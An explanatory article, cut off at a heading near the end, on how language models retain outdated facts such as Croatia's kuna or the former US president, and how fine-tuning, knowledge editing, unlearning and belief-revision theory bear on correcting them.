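# Making a language model forget outdated facts, and judging whether it has done so correctly

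## Outdated facts in a language model and the ways to change them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the program receives a passage, computes a probability for each possible next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Knowing Croatia's currency makes a sentence about money there easier to predict, so training on enough text stores facts in the parameters along with grammar. Nobody enters these facts individually, and a developer cannot correct one by editing a line in the model.

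An outdated fact is a statement that was true until a later one replaced it. Croatia, for example, used the kuna from 1994 until it adopted the euro on 1 January 2023. A model that gives the kuna as Croatia's current currency repeats what many pages once stated correctly, which is a different fault from giving an answer that was never right, such as the pound. Researchers have tried several ways to remove outdated facts from a trained model while keeping current ones, and they disagree about whether the old fact should be deleted, replaced with the new one, or kept as history.

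### Training cutoffs and the weight of old text

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date. The leading models of late 2026 were released soon after their cutoffs. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and the three smaller models sold beside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists March 2026, with a warning that the model's knowledge may reach only to January 2025 in some domains.

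A single date doesn't describe a model's knowledge well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for an earlier model, gives both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which users can expect the model to know the world well. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are in June 2026. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its training data ran to July 2025.

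The text a model predicts best can be years older than its newest training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions a model predicted best. They call that month the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia and weighted it threefold, the effective cutoff was March 2020, as expected. The RedPajama models fitted the 2019 versions best, even though their training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Another model, FalconRW, had no pages from wikipedia.org in its training data but still fitted the Wikipedia of about January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

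Cheng and colleagues traced the lag to two causes. Each new crawl by Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplied much of this training text, includes a lot of old material. The software that developers use to remove repeated pages also has trouble with near-copies, such as two versions of an article that differ by a few edits. A page from 2015 that gives prices in kuna therefore stays in the corpus, perhaps in several copies, while the newest facts have had only a few months to spread across the web.

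Answers to questions show the same lag. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored models against the answers for each year. Meta's Llama 2, whose training text ran to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training text contained relatively little about recent years, but they did not examine it. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and the size of the lag in current models is less well documented. Google DeepMind's warning suggests that knowledge still declines unevenly before the cutoff.

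### Writing a fact down with its dates

Changing a fact, or testing whether it has changed, requires a way to state it, usually as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Croatia, currency, kuna). Many experiments draw on Wikidata, a public database run alongside Wikipedia, which holds millions of such statements. A bare triple doesn't record when the fact was true, so the kuna triple seems to contradict (Croatia, currency, euro), even though each is true of its own period.

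Adding a start and an end date removes the contradiction. Zhao and colleagues attach to each question q a set of entries (a, t_s, t_e), where the answer a is correct if someone asks at a time t between t_s and t_e. The correct answers at time t are then

A(q, t) = { a : t_s ≤ t ≤ t_e }.

The entries for Croatia's currency are the dinar from 1991 to 1994, the kuna from 1994 to 2022, and the euro from 2023 with no end date. A(q, t) contains the kuna for t in 2015 and the euro for t in 2026. In this notation, an answer is outdated if it belongs to A(q, t) for some earlier t but not for the present one, and false if it belongs to A(q, t) for no t.

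Much of what follows depends on how a question fixes t. People who ask an undated question, such as "What is the currency of Croatia?", mean now. A dated question, such as "What did people in Zagreb pay with in 2015?", specifies the time. When a fact has changed once, the old answer is the one that was correct before the change (the kuna), and the current answer is the one that is correct now (the euro). Neighbouring facts are those close to the changed one in subject, relation or wording. The capital of Croatia and the currency of Hungary are both neighbours here, and neither changed when Croatia adopted the euro.

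Sometimes the old and new answers are both correct for a while. Croatian shops took both the kuna and the euro for the first two weeks of January 2023, so A(q, t) briefly had two members. Zhao and colleagues accept every answer whose period covers the date in question. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) avoids such overlaps. It collects 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches, and admits a change only if one person held the post at a time, the new term began where the old one ended, and the outgoing holder had served long enough to have been written about in the training text.

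To study what an outdated answer reveals about a model, Hossain and colleagues asked four openly available models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters an undated question about each post in their records. They then compared the probabilities of the old and new office-holders' names. In every model, the old name was more probable in 53 to 54 percent of the records. The researchers repeated the question with a date from the new holder's term. If a model still gave the new name very little probability, they counted the fact as absent from that model and dropped the record. This left 28 percent of the records for the smallest model and up to 66 percent for the others. In 4 to 10 percent of the remaining records, the old name was more probable without a date but clearly less probable with one.

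A model can thus give an outdated answer because the newer fact is missing from its weights, or because it holds both facts and produces the older one. The second cause is less common by this count, though the count depends on where the researchers set their threshold for absence, and the models are tiny compared with those that companies now sell. The second cause still matters because it makes little sense to repair a model by adding information it already holds. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models produce older facts because the training text repeats them more often, but they tested this only indirectly.

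### Four ways of dealing with an outdated fact

Most methods that change a model's weights use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning works the same way as the original training, but it uses different text and sometimes maximizes or minimizes a different quantity. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 5,000 questions paired with the answers for one target year, without mentioning the year in the questions. With 2022 as the target, the model scored up to 62 percent higher on new questions than the untuned model. They chose questions that the model could already answer correctly some of the time, because they wanted to steer it towards the newer knowledge it held rather than teach it new facts.

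Fine-tuning need not change every weight. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they adjust the entire model, a selected part of it, or parameters that the method adds. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used technique of the third kind. A model's weights are arranged in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where r is a small number. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 new numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million or so unchanged, which saves memory and time. However, removing the added matrices restores the original model, including its outdated fact about the kuna.

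Continued pretraining is further training of a finished model on newer text. Retraining a large model from scratch whenever the world changes costs too much, so a developer trains the existing one on recent news, web pages and reference works and relies on the newer statements to override the older ones. The procedure has no step that targets particular facts or marks outdated ones, such as the kuna being Croatia's currency.

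In knowledge editing, the operator specifies the fact and its new answer. Given (Croatia, currency, euro), the method changes the weights so that the model answers questions about Croatia's currency with the euro. The aim is to leave everything else the model does unchanged. Some methods first locate the weights that contribute most to the old answer and change only those.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The operator supplies a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, which contains examples used to preserve other behaviour. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on the forget set, which makes its text less probable. According to Qiu and colleagues, editing differs from unlearning in that it aims for a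 specific new answer, while unlearning may put nothing in the old answer's place. The distinction is not sharp, and *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) treats unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is "I don't know".

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and supply current documents with each question, usually through a search system. The model then reads that Croatia uses the euro and answers from the document. This approach depends on the documents being current. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions with and without an accompanying passage. When the passage was out of date, the models often gave older answers, even though their weights may have held newer ones. Unlearning can also interfere with this approach. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested whether a model could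 still use unlearned information when the prompt supplied it again, and found that many unlearning methods substantially damaged that ability.

### How the aim differs from privacy and copyright removal

*Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives privacy law as the main reason for unlearning, citing the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation and similar rules in Canada and California. In its example, a user leaves a service and asks the company to delete her data. The company must erase her records from its database and also remove their influence from any model it trained on them. Wang and colleagues also list outdated data as a reason, because stale records make a model perform worse. For language models, Qiu and colleagues add the removal of copyrighted text and of knowledge that would help someone do harm.

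When the law or a rights-holder requires a model to forget information, the model must not reveal it at all, whether or not a question carries a date. Replying "I don't know" is enough, provided that nobody can extract the information with cleverer questions, so attempts at extraction are one of the standard tests. The kuna, Croatia's former currency, is public knowledge and is wrong only as an answer about the present. A model that gives no answer about Croatia's currency has therefore failed the person who asked, and arguably nothing has leaked if it can still report what people paid with in 2015.

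The formal definition of unlearning fits outdated facts poorly for the same reason. It defines the ideal result as the model that would have come from training on D without D_u, where D is the training data and D_u is the forget set. This works for Alice, because her records are a definite part of D and removing them harms nobody else. But the outdated fact about Croatia is not confined to a definite part of D. Three decades of pages mention the kuna, most of them in passing, and the articles that announced the euro name the kuna as the currency it replaced. A model retrained without all of these pages would lose the history of the kuna, and quite possibly the news that the euro replaced it.

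Some removals lie between the two kinds. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, want models to forget scientific claims that later work has retracted, disproved or updated. An updated estimate, like the kuna, was once the best answer. A fabricated result was never true, but a reader may still need to know that a journal published it and then withdrew it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) addresses a similar problem with functions that a software library's maintainers have deprecated. A call to one of these functions may still be correct in a program that runs on the old release.

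## What the model should answer afterwards

To judge whether a model has correctly forgotten an outdated fact, researchers must first decide what it should answer afterwards. They use three specifications, often without stating which one. *Delete* means the model never gives the old answer again. *Replace* means it gives the current answer wherever it used to give the old one. *Date* means it gives the current answer to undated questions and the old answer to questions about the period when that answer was correct.

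The US presidency makes a good test because a former answer has become correct again. Donald Trump held the office from January 2017 to January 2021, Joe Biden held it until January 2025, and Trump has held it since. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024. Its old answer to "Who is the US president?" is Biden, and the current answer is Trump. The table gives the model's replies before any change, the right replies today, and the replies each specification would produce if a developer applied it literally.

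| Question | Before the change | Right reply now | Delete | Replace | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the US president? | Biden | Trump | No answer (wrong) | Trump | Trump |
| Who was president in 2023? | Biden | Biden | No answer (wrong) | Trump (wrong) | Biden |
| Who was president in 2019? | Trump | Trump | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| Who was the previous president? | Trump | Biden | Trump (wrong) | Trump (wrong) | Biden |
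| Which party does the president belong to? | Democratic | Republican | Democratic (wrong) | Democratic (wrong) | Democratic (wrong) |

The question about 2019 doesn't separate the specifications, since a model that answered "Trump" to everything about the presidency would get it right. The correct answer to the question about the previous president has changed from Trump to Biden, the reverse of the change for the undated question, so a method that only makes "Biden" less likely or "Trump" more likely worsens the model's answer to it. All three specifications fail in the last row because they cover the president's name but leave open what else should change with it.

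### The case for each specification

Unlearning research grew out of privacy requests, so it naturally assumes that the outdated fact should be deleted. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* sets a strict goal, that after a model unlearns an entity such as the actor Jackie Chan, it should no longer recall, generate or depend on any fact in the forget set, however the user phrases the question. Some tests of continued pretraining also assume deletion. In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) want the score on outdated answers to be as close to zero as possible. Their example of an outdated fact was Trump's presidency, which became current again in 2025.

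Deletion works best when there is no current answer or the operator doesn't know it. If a regulator has withdrawn a recommended dose and not yet set another, "I don't know" is better than the old figure. The operator also needs to know only that a fact has expired. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* notes this advantage for deprecated functions in code, where one of its methods suppresses the old call without requiring anyone to write a preferred one. These advantages don't help with the presidency, where a current answer exists and the old one is still right about 2023.

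*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing knowledge editing methods implicitly treat every edit as a wholesale replacement of the old fact. *Forgetting before Learning* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption as a rule: the updated model gives the new answer to the question and its rewordings, and its output stays the same for everything else. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a rewording. Suppose an edit changes the current president from Biden to Trump. If "Who was president in 2023?" counts as a separate question, the rule requires the model to keep its correct answer, "Biden". This reading is the most favourable to replacement, but it also requires the model to keep "Trump" as the previous president and "Democratic" as the president's party, and a test built on the rule would mark both errors as correct.

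Replace works well for claims that were never true. If a model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the right answer is Paris for every date since the tower was built, and the old answer isn't worth keeping. Replace is also defensible for a product whose users nearly always ask about the present, because it needs only one new answer per fact and no record of dates. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object in *History Matters* that editing research had treated correcting an error and updating an outdated fact as the same task.

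Huang and colleagues use the handover from Biden to Trump as their example. They want an edited model to give the new answer when the question carries a date after the change or no date, and the old answer when it carries a date before the change. Taken literally, the rule for earlier dates gives Biden for 2019, when Trump was president. The rule has to attach each answer to its own period, as A(q, t) does, and Huang and colleagues' method can take any number of periods. A year is also too coarse when the answer changes partway through it. Both 2021 and 2025 had two presidents, so "Who was president in 2021?" has two correct answers unless the question names a day.

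Many questions imply a time without stating one. "Why did the president sign the Inflation Reduction Act?" contains no year, but Biden signed that law in August 2022. "The previous president" has no fixed date and refers to a different person whenever the office changes hands. The table lists "date" as giving the right reply, but this assumes that such a question implies a past time. The three targets set by Huang and colleagues don't cover this kind of question.

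The main argument against the date option is that the old answer stays in the weights and can resurface. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) covers a related problem, in which a model must reason as if from an earlier day, for instance to make a forecast without using what happened next. It argues that unlearning is the wrong tool because unlearning aims to remove knowledge permanently, whereas this task requires suppressing it depending on the date in the question. Such control is hard, and the paper cites evidence that models with better recall of later events tend to include more of them in answers that should exclude them. The date option requires the same kind of control in both directions, so for a superseded drug dose a cautious developer might reasonably prefer to delete.

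### Correcting a mistake and keeping up with the world

Philosophers and computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. The dominant theory is the AGM model of 1985, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it represents what someone believes as a set of sentences K that already contains everything that follows logically from it. That is an idealization, since no person or program works out every consequence. The theory defines three operations on K:

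- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and puts nothing in its place.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result contradictory.

Revision combines the other two operations according to the Levi identity, K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". To revise by "Trump is president", one first gives up whatever implies that Trump isn't president, including "Biden is president", and then adds the new sentence. Ni and colleagues train models in the same order, first to forget and then to learn.

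Contraction is the formal counterpart of delete, and it can require removing more than one sentence. Suppose K contains "Biden is president", "Harris is vice president" and "If Harris is vice president, Biden is president". Removing only the first isn't enough, because the other two imply it. At least one of them must be removed too, and logic doesn't determine which. In the AGM model, a selection function picks the best of the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence, and the contraction keeps only the sentences that all the chosen subsets share. The function needs a ranking of beliefs by how much they are worth keeping. Gärdenfors proposed one called epistemic entrenchment, in which a law of nature, for example, normally ranks above a single factual statement.

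Language models pose a similar difficulty. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model which no longer recalls a fact directly can often still recover it by reasoning over related facts. Its method finds those chains of reasoning, joins them into a graph, and computes a minimum cut, which is the lowest-weight set of links whose removal breaks every chain. It then unlearns the supporting knowledge too. Belief revision has a close parallel called kernel contraction, which finds every minimal group of sentences that implies the unwanted one and removes at least one sentence from each group. This thoroughness is useful for removing a private address, but the facts that support Biden's presidency include the result of the 2020 election and Harris's term as vice president, which are true and worth keeping. A method that deletes an outdated fact more thoroughly may therefore have to remove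 more correct history.

Under another AGM rule, Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which means that someone who gives up a belief and then takes it back regains everything lost with it. The rule is meant to prevent needless losses, but it is the most disputed in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and drops the belief that she had children. If a reliable source later reports that Cleopatra had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Recovery can also fail when the facts change. A belief set from 2020 contains "Trump is president" and "Pence is vice president". If the first sentence is removed in 2021 and added back in 2025, with no other change in between, Recovery brings back the second, although the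 vice president is now JD Vance.

Recovery goes wrong here because the AGM model does not explicitly represent time. The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon made a more general form of this objection in a 1991 paper, reprinted as *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They use "revision" for adding new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for changing the knowledge base to match a world that has changed. Raising an employee's recorded salary by 5 percent is an update, because the old figure was not a mistake. They argue that no single set of rules suits both operations, and that the AGM rules would have to change drastically to describe update.

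A standard example shows how the two differ. Suppose someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If they learn that there is a book on the table, they should conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn instead that somebody has since put a book there, they can't conclude anything about the magazine, which may already have been on the table. What follows from "there is a book on the table" therefore depends on whether the sentence corrects the earlier picture or reports a later event.

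Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to every sentence, which shows how revision and update differ. Let p stand for the book, q for the magazine, t₁ for the time of the first report and t₂ for the time of the later one. The person starts with ⟨either p or q but not both, t₁⟩. Revision adds ⟨p, t₁⟩, so ⟨not q, t₁⟩ follows. Update adds ⟨p, t₂⟩ instead, so ⟨not q, t₁⟩ does not follow.

A model with the sentence ⟨Biden is president, 2023⟩ was right and still is. The news of January 2025 adds ⟨Trump is president, 2025⟩, which doesn't conflict with it. Replace treats this news as a revision, as if the model had been wrong about 2023. Delete treats it as a contraction, and Date correctly treats it as an update. Under all three, the undated sentence "Biden is president" must be removed because it is now false. They differ in how they treat the dated sentences, but the question-and-answer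 pairs that editing methods usually work with don't record dates.

The formal distinction between update and revision has limits. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) showed that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update rests on several strong assumptions that may restrict its use in AI. Real news can also call for both at once. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive may also reveal that the last one left a year earlier than the model's training text implied. The model then needs to update its answer about who holds the job now and correct its answer about when the last chief executive left.

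Deleting an old fact and replacing it with a newer one can also be logically impossible. Belief revision theorists treat replacement as a separate operation, K[p/q], whose result should contain q but not p. This is impossible whenever q implies p. In 2024 a model could correctly report that Trump had won a presidential election. The newer fact is that he has won two, and no consistent set of beliefs can contain that without the older one. The same is true of most running totals, such as a player's career goals or the number of countries that have ratified a treaty.

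### Which other answers should change

None of the three specifications gets the president's party right, because the party is a consequence of the changed fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that such consequences are the hard part of editing. Earlier researchers had said that an edited model should stay logically consistent, which makes editing a case of belief revision. Hase and colleagues reply that editing then inherits that field's unsolved problems, of which they list twelve.

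One problem is that a change often leaves several possible worlds open. Their examples include an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could make both American, both Canadian or both something else. They point out that claims of the form "it is not the case that X", where X used to be true, regularly cause this problem. A deletion is roughly an edit of that form. An edit stating only that Biden is no longer president doesn't specify whether Harris succeeded to the office, Trump won an election or somebody else took over, so it doesn't determine how the model should answer other questions about the office.

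Supplying the current answer settles only some of these questions. Once the model is told that Trump is president, it can infer the president's party from facts it already has. Its answer about who won the 2020 election should not change. Its answer about the vice president must change, but the model can't infer Vance from the edit, and might well infer Pence from what it knows about Trump's first term. The operator has to supply the vice president's name separately, or the model should at least become less certain about who holds the office.

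Hase and colleagues doubt that a list of right and wrong answers can capture everything an edit should do. The right answer to many related questions is a probability, which people find hard to label. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the animal being venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much.

The right answer also depends on context that editing requests leave out. A typical request pairs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" with a target such as "London", and gives no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. For outdated facts, the most important missing detail is the date. Without it, a request that pairs "The US president is" with "Trump" doesn't show whether the old answer was always wrong or used to be correct.

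Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit carries over to related facts. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and set dependencies between their properties by hand, so that, for example, a person's place of education made some occupations more likely. From this they generated sentences and trained a language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. Editing the language model changed the requested answer, but the model's probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones.

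The experiment used a simplified world and a model trained only on that world, so it doesn't measure the gap in a commercial model, but it does show that the failure persists when the right answers are not in dispute. Hase and colleagues also limit how much consistency to demand, because an agent that worked out every consequence of every new fact would never get anything else done. A change of president alone affects the cabinet, hundreds of other appointments and a good deal of policy.

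They also raise a more basic doubt about whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model that has learned from millions of authors may be more like a simulator of different speakers than a single speaker with one view of the world. In that case, it is unclear whose view an edit to "the president" changes. Characters in a short story set in 2022, for example, should still refer to President Biden. If the model is more like a database, nobody should expect it to work out the consequences of an edit, and the developer is responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

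### A retrained model as the standard

The formal definition of unlearning sets a different target from all three specifications, namely the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal. Their condition is

Dist(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of the difference between the two, taken over the randomness of training, and τ is a tolerance. They classify methods that train a model to reply "I don't know" as refusal, methods that lower the probability of an answer as suppression, and methods that write in a different answer as editing. These may all be useful, but in their view each enforces a policy that somebody has chosen, and a paper should say so.

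The standard is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which answers are acceptable. It also exposes models that score well without forgetting correctly. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question on a subject gets a perfect forgetting score if the test only counts old answers. A retrained model would still answer some of those questions from the rest of its data, so comparing the two would reveal the problem.

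The customary "gold standard" of retraining has critics even for privacy and copyright, where the forget set is comparatively definite. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that retraining removes particular items from the data but can't target what a model infers from patterns across many items, and that it guarantees nothing about outputs. Even if developers removed every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data, the model might still draw a recognizable Spiderman.

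Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that some methods can't reliably reach the standard. They studied methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent, on models trained in stages. In a simplified linear setting, they applied the same unlearning steps to two models that had learned the same two datasets in opposite orders. They proved that the difference between the models' predictions eventually grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a constant that depends on the forget set and the models' initial difference. After enough steps, the two models can't both be close to a single retrained model.

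Yu and colleagues found the same dependence on order in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in four different orders, then had it unlearn one of the datasets. The resulting damage to scores on a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percent between orders, and forgetting was generally slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. Their result doesn't extend to methods that also use a retain set. Still, a model that its developer has updated with successive rounds of newer text has also been trained in stages.

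For outdated facts, the standard fails earlier, because no choice of forget set produces the right answers. Suppose the forget set for Biden's presidency is narrow, say a few hundred pages that state it outright. A model retrained without those pages would still learn from other text written between 2021 and 2024 that Biden is the current president. Yoon and colleagues count this as correct unlearning because the remaining data support the answer, even though the answer is out of date.

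If the forget set included every page that treats Biden as president, the model would lose the history of his presidency, just as it would lose the history of the kuna. Asked who is president now, the retrained model would probably name Trump, the most recent president left in its data. That answer is right only because Trump returned to office. Asked about Croatia's currency after the same procedure, the model would name the dinar, which is long obsolete. Removing text can't give a model a fact from 2025 if its training text ends in 2024.

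A more suitable reference is a model trained today on good text, with both the old pages and the newer ones. Its training data would include reports from 2023 that call Biden president, reports of the handover in January 2025, and nearly two years of news about Trump's second term. Ideally it would give every reply in the table's "right reply now" column, including the party and the previous president. Because the previous president is Biden, it would fail a test that required the old answer never to appear.

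This reference is also an ideal. Hossain and colleagues found that a model can hold the newer fact and still give the older one, so training on recent text doesn't guarantee recent answers. Retraining a model for each changed fact is also too expensive. Qiu and colleagues conclude that retrained models can't serve directly as references for large language models, partly because there is so much data and partly because outside auditors can't access it. They instead state the goal in words, saying that the model should no longer memorize the content of the forget set and should preserve all other content. For an outdated fact, both demands apply to the same pages. For example, a 2023 news report that mentions "President Biden" supports the wrong answer about today but the right answer about 2023.

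## Why old and current facts are hard to separate in the weights

A model that can say that Croatia uses the euro today and used the kuna in 2015 must produce both answers from largely the same weights. The difficulty depends on how models store and retrieve facts, which researchers understand in broad terms.

### A layer as a linear memory

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and updates that list in dozens of successive layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token alone. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in the feed-forward steps.

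A feed-forward step first computes a list of activations, k, with one activation for each of several thousand units called neurons. It then multiplies k by a matrix W and adds the result, v = Wk, to the token's list of numbers. Equivalently, each neuron adds its column of W, which is a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

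This makes the layer a simple kind of memory. The key k is the model's representation of the subject at that point, for instance Croatia, and the value v is what the layer supplies about it. The memory has no separate place for each key's value, because every key goes through the same W.

ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, writes to this memory directly. To find which steps matter to a fact, they scrambled the subject's name in a prompt, then restored the model's internal states a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The feed-forward steps in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name stood out. To change Croatia's currency, ROME runs the model on several texts that end in "Croatia" and averages the activations at that token to get k. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "euro"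 when v\* replaces the layer's usual output, and changes W so that k returns v\*.

The simplest way to make that last change is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k),

where k·k is the sum of the squares of k's entries and kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v\* − Wk), which is v\*, as intended. The added matrix is one column times one row, so all its rows are multiples of each other. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one. It has the same form as a LoRA update with r = 1, except that a formula supplies the numbers instead of training.

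### What the write does to other keys

Multiplying W′ by some other key q shows the side effect:

W′q = Wq + [(k·q) / (k·k)] (v\* − Wk).

Changing the output for k also moves the output for q in the same direction, by a fraction of that change. The fraction depends on k·q, the overlap between the two keys. If both keys have length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between them.

In an invented example, each key and value has two numbers. The first number in a value represents support for "kuna" and the second support for "euro", and W starts as the matrix that returns every key unchanged. Croatia's key is (1, 0), so the memory returns (1, 0), the kuna. Writing v\* = (0, 1), the euro, for Croatia's key adds (−1, 1) to that output, and the output for every other key changes by that key's share of (−1, 1).

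| Key | Overlap with k | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank: (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1), euro | (0, 1), euro |
| "Croatia" in "In 2015, Croatia used the": (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6), kuna | (0, 1.4), euro (wrong) |
| "Croatia" in "Croatia's currency in 2015 was the": (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0), kuna | (0, 1), euro (wrong) |

The distant key keeps its value. The near key receives 80 percent of the change, which is enough to turn a correct answer about 2015 into a wrong one. In the last row, the date comes after the subject. This kind of transformer reads from left to right, so the key it computes at "Croatia" can't depend on "2015" and is the same as the key for "Croatia's currency today is the". Because the two prompts share a key, no choice of W can return a different value for each.

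The single value could still be a mixture that supports both answers, and later layers could select between them after the model processes the date. An unedited model that answers dated questions correctly presumably does something similar, and Huang and colleagues have measured where information about time enters the computation. But ROME's search for v\* rewards only the new answer.

When the dated and undated keys differ, a more careful write can separate them. It replaces the row kᵀ / (k·k) with a row u whose overlap is 1 with the undated key and 0 with the dated one. In the example, u is about (1, −1.33), and the dated question keeps the kuna while the undated one gets the euro. But the key for the European Central Bank, which the simple write did not affect, now has an overlap of −1.33 with u. Its value changes from (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), so its answer becomes the kuna. If the two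 keys have length 1 and overlap c, the shortest possible u has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.7 for an overlap of 0.8 and 7.1 for an overlap of 0.99. The more similar the model's representations of past and present Croatia are, the larger the write needed to separate them, and the more it can disturb everything else.

Real keys have thousands of entries, so a write has far more room to avoid other keys than two dimensions allow. ROME takes advantage of this by using C⁻¹k in place of k in the row:

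W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C summarizes the keys that the layer produces on a large sample of Wikipedia text. Dividing by C weakens the write along directions that are common in ordinary text. For an identical key, the fraction is still exactly 1.

### Unlearning Paris and losing Madrid

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent don't choose a key explicitly, but they write to the memory in the same way. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, express the change that training makes to a feed-forward matrix as

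ΔW = Σₜ gₜ ⊗ aₜ,

where aₜ is the list of numbers entering the matrix at token t, gₜ is the gradient at its output, and ⊗ multiplies a column by a row. Each training step is therefore a sum of rank-one writes, with aₜ as the key. For two facts that each involve a single token, the similarity of their updates is the cosine between the keys times the cosine between the gradients. If both are high, unlearning one fact pushes the weights in nearly the direction that would unlearn the other.

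*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a 2025 progress report, found that making a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also made it unlearn "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75 percent as strongly. The false statement "The capital of Italy is Paris" was unaffected. According to the report, this happens because training can make "Paris" less likely in several ways that also damage other facts, such as making the model forget what "capital" means or that a noun often follows "is".

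The report doesn't name the model or the measure behind the 75 percent, but Sondej and Yang (2025) give both for a similar result in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They computed the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is". They then computed updates for other facts and measured the cosine similarity of each to the Paris update. The similarity was 84 percent for Spain and Madrid, and about 10 percent or less for facts of another kind, such as water containing hydrogen.

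Sondej and Yang calculated these updates without applying them. The cosine predicts the effect of a first small step, because such a step changes the loss on a second fact in proportion to the overlap of the two gradients. It is a less reliable guide to the result of a long unlearning run. A model with one billion parameters may also separate facts less well than a large one.

In their translations of the original sentence, the overlap was 54 percent for German, 48 percent for Spanish, 16 percent for Russian and 4 percent for Portuguese. The update thus affected a different fact in the same English wording more than the same fact in another language. A developer who unlearns an outdated fact from one set of English sentences therefore risks both over-forgetting and under-forgetting. A dated question about the kuna shares its subject, its answer and most of its wording with the undated one,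 so it is likely to be among the most affected, though neither work tested such a pair.

### Writing only where facts differ

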